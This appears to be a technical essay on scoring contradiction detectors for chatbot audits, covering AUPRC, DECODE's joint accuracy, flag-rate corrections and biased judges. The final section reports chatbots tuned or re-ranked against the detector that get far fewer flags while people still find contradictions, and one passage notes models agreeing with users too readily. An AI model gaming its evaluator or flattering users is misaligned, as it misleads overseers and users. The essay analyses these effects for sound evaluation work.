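The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is useful when an auditor wants to search real conversations for contradictions and is comparing detectors that give graded scores, but hasn't yet chosen a threshold. Contradictions should be about as common in the test replies as in the audited conversations, or the auditor should recalculate the area for the audit's base rate. The report should give the base rate and the number of contradictions alongside the area, because an AUPRC of 0.30 is far better than chance at a base rate of 1% but worse than chance on a balanced set.

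AUROC is more useful for checking whether a detector separates contradictions from consistent replies equally well in two data sets with different base rates, if the labelling rules and the mix of easy replies are similar. But it is a poor guide to the reviewers' workload. For DECODE's raw conversations, Nie and colleagues reported AUROC but not AUPRC. Even with their best detector's AUROC of 87.16%, the average contradiction had about 610 consistent replies ranked above it, if that score covers the roughly 5,165 bot replies. AUPRC would have shown more clearly how the detectors compared near the top of the ranking.

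Once the auditor has chosen a threshold or knows how many replies people can check, they should choose between detectors by comparing precision and recall at that point. For instance, if at least half of the flags must be right, detector A can find three of the five contradictions and B only two, although B has the larger area under both curves.

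## When does joint accuracy say more than detection alone?

A detector can flag a contradictory reply for the wrong reason and still be scored as correct under precision, recall and the areas under the curves. Under joint accuracy, it must also find the earlier statements that the reply contradicts. Joint accuracy can therefore reveal large differences between detectors that score equally well on detection, which matters if reviewers rely on the detector to show them where to look. It is much less useful when contradictions are rare, because most replies are then consistent, and a detector is scored as correct on those simply for not flagging them.

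### How DECODE scores the evidence

DECODE has two subtasks: deciding whether the last message of a dialogue contradicts anything earlier, and listing the evidence for that decision. The crowdworker who wrote each contradiction also supplied the reference list of evidence.

To produce a list with the utterance-based design, Nie and colleagues include every earlier message whose pair with the reply scores above a second threshold, η:

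evidence = { *i* : *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) > η }

The bot's reply scored 0.03, 0.91 and 0.12 against three earlier statements. Only the second statement counts as evidence if the threshold η is 0.5, but the third does too if η is 0.1.

The strict score is the share of test dialogues in which both the label and the list exactly match the reference. The correct list for a consistent dialogue is empty. Always answering "consistent" scores 50%, so a detector evidently gets full credit for a consistent dialogue if it flags nothing.

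The whole-history design can't produce such a list, so it has no strict score to set beside its 97% detection accuracy.

### Similar detection, different evidence

The table shows how RoBERTa did on DECODE's main test with the utterance-based design.

| Training data | Detection accuracy | Strict score | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI + MNLI | 77.40% | 47.70% | 63.3% | 84.6% |
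| Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 63.09% | 85.1% | 61.2% |
| ANLI (round 3) | 81.59% | 69.11% | 88.2% | 64.3% |
| All except DECODE | 86.67% | 66.95% | 78.0% | 83.4% |
| DECODE | 93.19% | 80.86% | 87.9% | 87.2% |

Training on SNLI and MNLI gave slightly better detection than training on Dialogue NLI, but the difference was only 36 of 4,216 dialogues and could be chance. On the strict score, the Dialogue NLI detector was ahead by about 649 dialogues, and the SNLI and MNLI detector scored below the 50% it would have got by never flagging anything.

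If a detector lists no evidence when it answers "consistent", the whole drop from detection accuracy to strict score comes from the contradictory half of the test. The SNLI and MNLI detector's 29.7-point drop then means it gave the right label with the wrong evidence in 59% of contradictory dialogues, compared with 27% for the Dialogue NLI detector.

Evidence F1 would not have shown this difference, since it was 72.4% for one detector and 71.2% for the other. The SNLI and MNLI detector tended to list too many messages, which makes the list wrong even when the label is right. The Dialogue NLI detector left out more of the evidence, but probably mostly in dialogues where it missed the contradiction altogether, which detection accuracy already counts as errors.

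Two other detectors also rank differently on the two measures. Adding SNLI, MNLI and Dialogue NLI to the ANLI training data raised detection accuracy by 5 points but lowered the strict score by 2.

Even the best detectors scored about 12 points lower on joint accuracy than on detection alone. Of the models trained on DECODE, RoBERTa fell from 93.19% to 80.86% and Electra from 93.17% to 81.19%. By the same calculation, each gave the right label but the wrong evidence in about a quarter of the contradictory dialogues.

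### Why multiplying the two accuracies gives the wrong answer

Some studies publish an accuracy for each subtask but no joint accuracy. Let *A* be the share of cases with the right label and *B* the share with the right evidence. Joint accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the two. It is lowest when the errors never fall on the same case, so that the two error rates add up:

max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) ≤ joint accuracy ≤ min(*A*, *B*)

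Suppose a detector gets the label right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the evidence right in 800. Its joint accuracy depends on how many cases have both a label error and an evidence error.

| How the errors fall | Cases with both errors | Cases with any error | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| Independently | 20 | 280 | 72% |
| Every label error is also an evidence error | 100 | 200 | 80% |

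If a detector is 90% accurate at detecting contradictions and 80% accurate at identifying the evidence, its joint accuracy is 72% only if the two kinds of error are independent. In a consistency audit they usually aren't, because a detector that misses a contradiction normally lists no evidence for it, and one that flags a consistent reply lists evidence when there should be none.

In the utterance-based design, a wrong label always comes with a wrong evidence list if the two thresholds are equal, because flagging a reply then means that at least one pair scored above η. Joint accuracy therefore equals evidence accuracy, as in the last row of the table. If Nie and colleagues used equal thresholds, the DECODE-trained detector's evidence accuracy was 80.86%, and multiplying it by the detection accuracy would have given 75.4%. For the Dialogue NLI detector, multiplying would have given 48.3%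 instead of 63.09%, wrongly putting the detector below the score for never flagging.

### Thresholds and near misses

Joint accuracy depends on both thresholds. A higher η would shorten the SNLI and MNLI detector's lists and might raise its strict score considerably, so some of its deficit could come from the choice of threshold. AUPRC doesn't depend on a single threshold but also doesn't check the evidence.

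The strict score also gives no partial credit. Suppose a bot mentions having a sister, later mentions sharing a flat with her, and then says that it is an only child. The reference list contains both earlier statements. A detector that lists only the first gets the same zero as one that lists an unrelated remark, although a reviewer would need only the first statement to see the contradiction. If the evidence is mainly for reviewers, the auditor could count a contradiction as found when the detector's highest-scoring earlier statement is on the reference list.

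People may also disagree about which statements belong on the evidence list. Someone else might have left out the shared flat, since it only repeats that the sister exists. DECODE's checkers confirmed the contradictions in the test set, but each list came from the writer alone. If the writer marked a message by the other speaker, the utterance-based detector could not match the list.

### When contradictions are rare

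On DECODE's raw conversations, a detector that never flags a contradiction would score 95.73% on both detection and joint accuracy, because an empty evidence list is correct for every consistent reply.

A good detector can do worse than that. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies are contradictions. A detector flags 36 of them and identifies the right evidence for 26. It also flags 35 consistent replies. These rates are compatible with the DECODE-trained detector's results on the main test.

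| | Replies | Right label | Right label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| Consistent replies | 960 | 925 | 925 |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 951 |

The detector's joint accuracy is 95.1%, lower than the 96.0% it would score by never flagging anything. Even if it found all 40 contradictions with perfect evidence, its joint accuracy would rise by only 1.4 points.

Other benchmarks also give models credit for reporting no mistakes. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), language models look for the first mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. A model's answer counts as correct if neither the model nor the human annotators found a mistake, so a model that never reports one gets credit for every record in which the annotators found none.

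An auditor should therefore report joint accuracy on contradictory replies separately, along with the false-alarm rate on consistent ones. In the example, the detector flags the reply and identifies the right evidence for 65% of contradictions, and it flags 3.6% of consistent replies. The number of flags that are fully right is also worth reporting. Of the detector's 71 flags, 36 (51%) are on real contradictions, but only 26 (37%) also point to the right statements.

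Separating the two groups would also make DECODE's published results easier to interpret. The strict score averages the accuracies on contradictory and consistent dialogues, and neither accuracy can exceed 100%. The DECODE-trained detector scored 80.86%, so it was fully right on at least 62% of contradictions. It was fully right on at most 75%, because it gave the wrong evidence for about 25%.

The possible ranges are much wider for the weaker detectors. The SNLI and MNLI detector was fully right on at most 41% of contradictions, and the Dialogue NLI detector on between 26% and 73%. Because these ranges overlap, the Dialogue NLI detector's higher strict score may come entirely from raising fewer false alarms.

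### Naming the source of the conflict

A detector can also identify what a flagged reply conflicts with. *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives each reply from a task-oriented assistant three yes-or-no labels, one each for conflict with the user's current request, the earlier dialogue, and the assistant's database.

In their example, a user has asked about a petrol station called Valero and wants a route there that avoids heavy traffic. The assistant offers a route to Willows Market and says there is heavy traffic. This reply conflicts with the request, with the earlier discussion of Valero, and with the database, which lists no traffic at Willows Market.

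Overall accuracy in CI-ToD is the share of replies for which all three labels are right. The best model, BART, scored 51.3%, compared with 93.2% for people. A model that never flagged anything would score only about 35%, the share of replies in the data set that have no conflict, so a score near 50% doesn't mean the model is guessing.

CI-ToD also shows that multiplying separate accuracies can badly underestimate joint accuracy. A model that never flags anything would be right about the request in 51.5% of cases, the earlier dialogue in 78.6% and the database in 47.9%. Multiplying these gives 19%, but the model would be right about all three in 35% of cases because the conflicts tend to occur together. An inconsistent reply has nearly two of the three on average.

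For an audit of self-contradiction, the label for earlier dialogue matters most. BART's F1 was lowest on that label, at 0.510, compared with 0.744 for requests and 0.761 for the database. BERT had a higher F1 on earlier dialogue, 0.555, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.0%, so an auditor who chose by overall accuracy would pick BART even though it did worse on the label that matters most.

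*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the detector explain the contradiction in words. A program compares the explanation with a reference and accepts it if the two are similar enough in meaning. This allows for different wording, but it adds another threshold, and an explanation could resemble the reference overall but get the crucial detail wrong.

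Their data set shows why an explanation is worth having. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from existing collections of human conversation, so a model could score well by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style. Fine-tuning raised the detection accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 63.8% to 97.4%, but detection accuracy alone can't rule out that possibility.

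### Scoring detection and location separately

In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) score the two subtasks separately, but for voices instead of statements. They gave 12 audio-language models five turns by one speaker and asked whether the voice stayed the same. In a separate prompt, they asked which turn, if any, was in a different voice. Each of the 606 dialogues has three versions: one unaltered, one with a turn converted to a voice of another gender, and one with a turn converted to a similar voice. Both scores give half the weight to the unaltered versions and half to the altered ones.

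Separate scores show which subtask a model fails at, but they can hide conflicting answers. Audio-Flamingo-3 called 99.2% of the unaltered dialogues consistent. When asked to name the inconsistent turn in those same dialogues, it never gave the correct answer, "none", so its joint accuracy on them would be zero.

The location score also rewards models for naming no turns, because it is an F1 that equals 1 when the correct list and the model's list are both empty. Phi-4-multimodal almost never named a turn, so it scored 99.7% on unaltered dialogues and 0.1% on altered ones. Its average of 49.9% was the third-highest location score among the 12 models.

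The bounds give a good estimate of Phi-4's joint accuracy if we apply them to each group of dialogues separately. On unaltered dialogues, Phi-4 gave the right label in 78.8% of cases and, correctly, named no turn in 99.7%, so it was right on both in 78.5% to 78.8%. On altered dialogues, it was right on both in at most 0.1%. Averaging the two groups gives about 39%. Multiplying its overall scores for detection (51.7%) and location (49.9%) would have given 26%.

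"Joint accuracy" doesn't always mean the share of cases that are fully right. *TRAIL* (2025), a test of how well language models find errors in records of AI agents' work, reports a joint accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro of 18% on one set of tasks and 5% on another. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), this is the share of a model's reported errors that match a real error in both place and type. It doesn't reward a model for leaving correct steps alone or penalize it for missing errors. That makes it closer to precision than to DECODE's strict score, so the TRAIL and DECODE scores aren't comparable.

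### When one mistake spoils the rest of a conversation

Dialogue state tracking means keeping a record of what a user wants, such as the area, day and number of guests for a booking. It has a stricter measure, joint goal accuracy, which is the share of turns at which the whole record is exactly right. The record carries over from turn to turn, so an early mistake usually makes every later turn wrong.

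Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, give a six-turn example in which the tracker fails, at the third turn, to record that the hotel is in the centre and has no stars. The record stays incomplete until the end, so only two turns count as right and joint goal accuracy is 33%. Yet the tracker handled the new information correctly in four of the six turns. One of its two mistakes is debatable, because it recorded a church that the user had said "sounds perfect" but that the reference record left out.

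Early mistakes like this are common. In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tested a tracker called SOM-DST on 999 conversations. Its record was wrong at the end of 642 of them, and in most of those the first error came near the beginning.

The measure can also change which tracker looks best. Dey and colleagues compared two trackers on 7,368 turns. TripPy had the whole record right in 14 more turns than SOM-DST, but handled the new information correctly in 209 fewer. They propose partial credit for a turn whose only errors come from earlier turns. The credit is 1 − exp(−λ*x*), where *x* is the number of turns since the last new mistake and λ sets how quickly the credit rises. With λ at 0.5, the example conversation scores 46% instead of 33%. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) objects that one new mistake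 still cancels everything else the tracker got right in that turn.

Scoring each item of the record separately is too lenient. Most of the 30 possible items are empty at any given time, so a tracker that records nothing still gets about 81% of them right, for the same reason that a detector that never flags anything scores well when contradictions are rare.

A detector that stores facts from each reply, as *VISTA* and SKG-Eval do, can carry a mistake forward. Even when mistakes don't carry over, scoring whole conversations as right or wrong is harsh. A detector that is right on 95% of replies, with independent errors, would get every reply right in only 36% of 20-reply conversations. DECODE's strict score avoids this build-up of errors because it checks only one reply per dialogue.

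The same caution applies to scores for the chatbots themselves. Labruna and colleagues removed details from task-oriented conversations and had a language model fill them in. They report an accuracy of only 0.14 for whole dialogues. That figure alone doesn't show whether a typical failed dialogue had one wrong detail or ten.

If a detector uses stored facts, an auditor can measure the effect of earlier mistakes by running it twice, once normally and once with the stored facts corrected by hand before each reply. The difference between the two scores is the part of the loss caused by mistakes carried forward.

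## Can the share of flagged replies be used to compare chatbots?

The share of flagged replies can rank chatbots correctly if the detector makes mistakes about equally often on each of them. False alarms then raise every chatbot's score by about the same amount, so individual wrong flags matter less than they do in a search for contradictions. But in practice, false-alarm rates often differ between chatbots. A developer can also tune a chatbot against the detector until it gets almost no flags, even though it still contradicts itself often.

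### DECODE's scores for different bots

For each type of bot, Nie and colleagues compared their best detector's average contradiction score with the share of the bot's utterances that people had marked as contradictions. The Pearson correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship, so bots that contradicted themselves more often tended to get higher scores.

The correlation comes from a small number of bots, at most 28, because the conversations contain about 5,165 bot utterances and each bot had at least 180. With eight bots, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.96. The human-judged rates are uncertain too. If people mark 13 of a bot's 180 utterances as contradictions, its true rate could be from 4% to 12%, which is roughly the gap between the most and least consistent types of bot. A correlation also doesn't show whether the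 scores are too high or too low overall, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

The detector flagged 74.3% of the contradictions that all three annotators had agreed on, 22.9% of all bot utterances, and 5.5% of the human users' messages. Going by the human labels, three in four of the bots' flags were false alarms, which account for most of the gap between bots and people. This weakens Nie and colleagues' reading of the results as a sign that the detector can tell consistent speakers from inconsistent ones, although people probably do contradict themselves less than these bots did.

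### Asking chatbots about what they have said

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, avoid waiting for contradictions to turn up by asking chatbots about their earlier statements. The test works as follows:

1. Two chatbots talk to each other for up to 15 turns. One of them is the bot under test.
2. After each message from the tested bot, a program looks for names, places, dates and similar items. In "I would love to visit New York next year", it finds "New York" and "next year". If it finds nothing, it asks nothing.
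3. A language model writes a question about each item, such as "Where would you like to visit next year?", and the program puts one of these questions to the tested bot.
4. People or an NLI model judge whether the answer contradicts the original message. The main conversation continues as if nobody had asked.

The team tested four chatbots, using RoBERTa trained on MNLI as the NLI model. For comparison, three experts from their lab chatted with each bot at least ten times, tried to make it answer questions about its earlier statements, and rated its consistency from 0 to 1.

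| Chatbot | Experts' consistency rating | Contradictory answers, judged by people | Contradictory answers, judged by NLI | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 0.85 | 24.3% | 25.5% | 5.42 |
| DialoGPT | 0.64 | 37.8% | 32.6% | 2.13 |
| DialoFlow | 0.60 | 41.0% | 35.9% | 4.37 |
| Blender | 0.41 | 44.1% | 42.8% | 6.37 |

All three methods put the bots in the same order. Four bots can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order would match the experts' about 4% of the time. But the order of the middle two, DialoGPT and DialoFlow, is uncertain. People judged about 430 of DialoGPT's answers and 870 of DialoFlow's, and with samples of that size the true difference could plausibly be from −2 to 9 percentage points.

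The choice of conversation partner also affected the ranking. People judged 50% of DialoGPT's answers contradictory when it talked to Plato, the highest share of any bot with that partner, but 30% when it talked to another copy of itself.

Li and colleagues report that 100 conversations per pair of bots are enough to reproduce the experts' order 95% of the time. This is probably too optimistic, because they drew the samples from a pool of about 200 conversations per pair that already gave the experts' order. Larger samples include more of that pool, so they are more likely to give the same order.

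The NLI model agreed with people much less on single answers, with a correlation of 0.436 and an F1 of 0.655. Together with the flag rates, these scores imply that it found about 65% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 20% of the consistent answers. There happened to be about as many false alarms as missed contradictions, so the model's total of 34% flagged was close to the 37% flagged by people. The team had also chosen the threshold of 0.15 by testing several against the same human labels. At the default of 0.5, the model would have flagged only 23.5% of answers.

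### What provoking contradictions changes

Contradictions provoked by inserted questions take much less human time to collect. In ordinary chats between students and the bots, annotators found 0.50 contradictions per conversation. Each conversation took 246 seconds to hold and 59 to annotate, so each contradiction took about ten minutes of human work. With inserted questions, annotators found 1.69 contradictions per conversation and needed 24 seconds per conversation, or 14 seconds per contradiction.

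Provoking contradictions also makes an imprecise detector more useful. If 37% of answers are contradictory, about two-thirds of this NLI model's flags are correct. If 1% of answers were contradictory and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 3% of its flags would be correct.

But the test now measures how often a bot contradicts itself when asked again about a name, place or date, rather than how often a user would run into a contradiction. If a bot calls itself a stay-at-home mom, it would not be asked whether it has children, because its statement contains no name, place or date.

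The ranking also depends on whether the auditor counts flagged answers per question or per conversation. Plato was the most consistent bot per question, but the NLI model flagged an average of 1.38 of its answers per conversation, compared with 0.69 of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT's count was lower because it mentioned fewer things that the program could ask about. A bot that avoids saying anything specific will therefore do well on a count per conversation.

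The experts were also provoking the bots, so their agreement doesn't show whether the order would hold in ordinary use. For the ordinary chats, Li and colleagues report only an average over all the bots.

*MultiChallenge* (2025) includes 50 conversations in which the user's last message invites the model to contradict an earlier answer. In one, the assistant has told the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later suggests that all that's left is to choose a book, and most leading models at the time agreed. A model might agree because it has lost track of the instructions it gave or because it agrees with users too readily, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

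Abdulhai and colleagues have a language model answer a fixed list of questions about the persona, without asking the chatbot and using only the conversation so far. A judge then compares the answers with the persona. The same questions can be used for every chatbot with the same persona, so a bot can't reduce the number of questions by saying less. However, this method measures only agreement with the persona, and a bot can keep to its persona while contradicting itself about everything else.

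### Correcting the flag rate

An auditor who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the true rate of contradictions from the flag rate. In the symbols of the precision formula, with base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-alarm rate *A*:

flag rate = *bR* + (1 − *b*)*A*

Solving for *b* gives:

true rate = (flag rate − *A*) / (*R* − *A*)

If a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8% of replies, the estimated true rate is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

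The correction can make things worse if the error rates come from a different set of conversations. On DECODE's balanced human-bot set, the best detector's false-alarm rate was about 4.9%. Suppose an auditor used that figure to correct the flag rate in the raw conversations:

| What the rates cover | Flag rate | Rate of contradictions after correction | Rate according to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
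| All 8,933 utterances | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| Bot utterances only | 22.9% | 25.9% | 7.4% |

The corrected rate is about three and a half times the annotated rate in both rows. For the bots' utterances, it is even less accurate than the uncorrected flag rate. The bots' actual false-alarm rate in these conversations was 18.8%, and using that figure would necessarily have given the annotated rate of 7.4%. Annotators probably missed some contradictions, so the correction may be less wrong than it looks. Still, an auditor using the formula has to measure the error rates on the conversations being audited.

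When contradictions are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected contradiction rate. Suppose the true contradiction rate is 1%, recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The detector will flag 5.75% of replies. If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate at 4%, the corrected rate is 2.3%. If the estimate is 6%, the corrected rate is −0.3%, which is impossible.

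### How much do automatic flags add to human labels?

Measuring the detector's error rates requires people to label some replies, and those labels alone give an estimate of the contradiction rate. An auditor should therefore check whether the automatic flags make that estimate more precise.

Recent work offers several ways of combining the two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides them into methods that estimate the judge's error rates, such as Rogan–Gladen, and methods that don't. The best known of the second kind is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The auditor labels a random sample of the replies, runs the detector on all of them, and calculates:

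estimate = contradiction rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in all replies − flag rate in sample)

In basic PPI, λ is 1. If people find contradictions in 2% of the sample, and the detector flags 7.5% of the sample and 8% of all replies, the estimate is 2 + (8 − 7.5), or 2.5%. The method adjusts the human estimate upwards because the sample seems to have slightly fewer contradictions than the full set of replies. PPI++, a refinement, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is small when the detector is poor.

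Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. The table uses their formulas for the detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming a true contradiction rate of 1%, 1,000 human labels and unlimited automatic ones. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

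| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.93 |
| PPI | 0.70 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate three times less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ is slightly more precise than the human labels alone, but all the automatic flags together improve the estimate only as much as about 115 extra human labels would. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, they would improve it as much as about 960 extra labels. Even with the 5% rate, the detector would be much more useful in a test designed to provoke contradictions. If 40% of answers were contradictory, 1,000 human labels combined with the flags would be as precise as about 2,460 human labels alone.

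Lee and colleagues similarly find that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it must be right at least 85% of the time to have any advantage. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

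Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction, unlike PPI, stays unbiased when contradictions are more common in the labelled sample than in the audited replies, provided that *R* and *A* are the same in both. An auditor could therefore measure recall on provoked contradictions, which are much easier to collect. But they may also be easier to detect, which would lead the auditor to overestimate recall.

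### When the detector treats chatbots differently

To rank chatbots, an auditor doesn't always need to correct the flag rates. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that if a judge has the same error rates on two models, then:

difference in flag rates = (*R* − *A*) × true difference

For DECODE's best detector on the raw conversations, *R* − *A* is 0.555. A bot with a contradiction rate of 12% should therefore have a flag rate about 4.4 percentage points higher than a bot with a contradiction rate of 4%.

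Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the largest *R* − *A*, and show that F1 can favour a different one. In one of their examples, the first judge has a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, while the second has 57% and 8%. The first has the larger *R* − *A* but the lower F1. But *R* − *A* doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. If only 1% of replies were contradictory, detecting the same small difference between two chatbots would take about 11% more replies with the first judge than with the second.

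Unequal error rates are a more serious problem, because checking more replies doesn't help. Suppose one bot contradicts itself in 3% of replies and a second does so in 2%. The detector has 75% recall on both, but its false-alarm rate is 5% on the first bot and 8% on the second, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. It will flag 7.1% of the first bot's replies and 9.3% of the second's, so the more consistent bot will look worse. Correcting both figures with the first bot's error rates gives 3.0% and 6.2%, which makes the second bot look even worse by comparison.

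The rarer contradictions are, the closer two bots' false-alarm rates must be for their flag rates to be reliably compared. If the bots contradict themselves in 1% and 0.5% of replies, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will give them flag rates only 0.375 points apart. About 29,000 replies from each bot would be enough to make that difference statistically significant, and an NLI model can check that many with little compute. But the difference would disappear if the false-alarm rate were 0.4 points higher on the more consistent bot.

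*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a reversed ranking, though it concerns right and wrong answers, not contradictions. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
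|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with an *R* − *A* of 0.09 compared with 0.38. Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong result more extreme, and the interval did not reveal the error. With separate error rates, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them.

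Fiedler recommends measuring *R* − *A* for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. Passing this check doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, Mistral passed, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically level.

Differences of this kind seem to be common. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) found that automatic scores for machine translation misjudge some systems more than others. In the test by Li and colleagues, the flag rates for Plato and Blender should have been about 9 points apart, given the human labels and the NLI model's overall error rates. They were 17 points apart, so the model probably had different error rates on the two bots, which happened to exaggerate a real difference.

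DECODE's human users are an extreme case. The model flagged 5.5% of their messages, and correcting that rate with the error rates measured on the bots' replies gives an impossible contradiction rate of −24%.

An auditor comparing chatbots therefore needs human labels for each one, and enough of them to detect the difference they care about. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) calculated the smallest difference in the share of adequate outputs that such a comparison can detect. With 1,000 human ratings, it was 4.3 percentage points. Adding 1,000 ratings from an automatic metric with 70% accuracy reduced it only to 4.0.

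### When a developer optimises against the detector

Flag rates become much less reliable once a developer has used the detector to improve the chatbot. Nie and colleagues tried this with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, using the detector to re-rank several candidate replies so that the bot would avoid those with high contradiction scores. The candidates came either from beam search, which keeps the most probable wordings, or from top-*k* sampling, which picks each word at random from the 40 most probable.

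| Method | Flagged by the detector | Contradictory according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-*k* sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-*k* sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

These rates are high because the team chose conversations in which half of the original replies were contradictions. Before re-ranking, the detector and the human judges agreed closely. After re-ranking the top-*k* samples, the detector flagged 96% fewer contradictions, but the human judges found only 19% fewer.

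This was less likely with beam search, because its candidates were often slight rewordings of each other and the detector flagged them all. When the candidates were more varied, there was nearly always one that the detector didn't flag. Some of those replies were consistent, but others were contradictions that the detector missed. Nie and colleagues warn that the flag rates after re-ranking are too optimistic, because the same detector chose the replies and scored them.

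The detector's earlier error rates also no longer apply after re-ranking. People judged 25.6% of the re-ranked top-*k* replies contradictory and the detector flagged 1.1%, so its recall on them was at most about 4%, compared with 74.3% on DECODE's raw conversations. Using the old error rates to correct the flag rate would give a negative estimate of the contradiction rate.

An audit can unintentionally test a chatbot with the same detector the bot uses to choose its replies. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested the DECODE detector on conversations with four chatbots, one of which used DECODE to re-rank its replies. Any contradictions left in that bot's replies had already got past DECODE once. Human labels like those in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, the source of the conversations, can still show whether re-ranking made a bot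 more consistent.

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores carries the same risk. Abdulhai and colleagues used a language-model judge's consistency scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that earn higher rewards. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%, but they measured it with the same kind of judge, so some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to write replies that the judge scores highly. A second detector that wasn't used in training would be a better check, unless it makes the same mistakes as the first, as two NLI models trained on the same data probably would. To find out how much of the improvement is real, people would have to label new conversations from the model before and after training, without knowing which were which.
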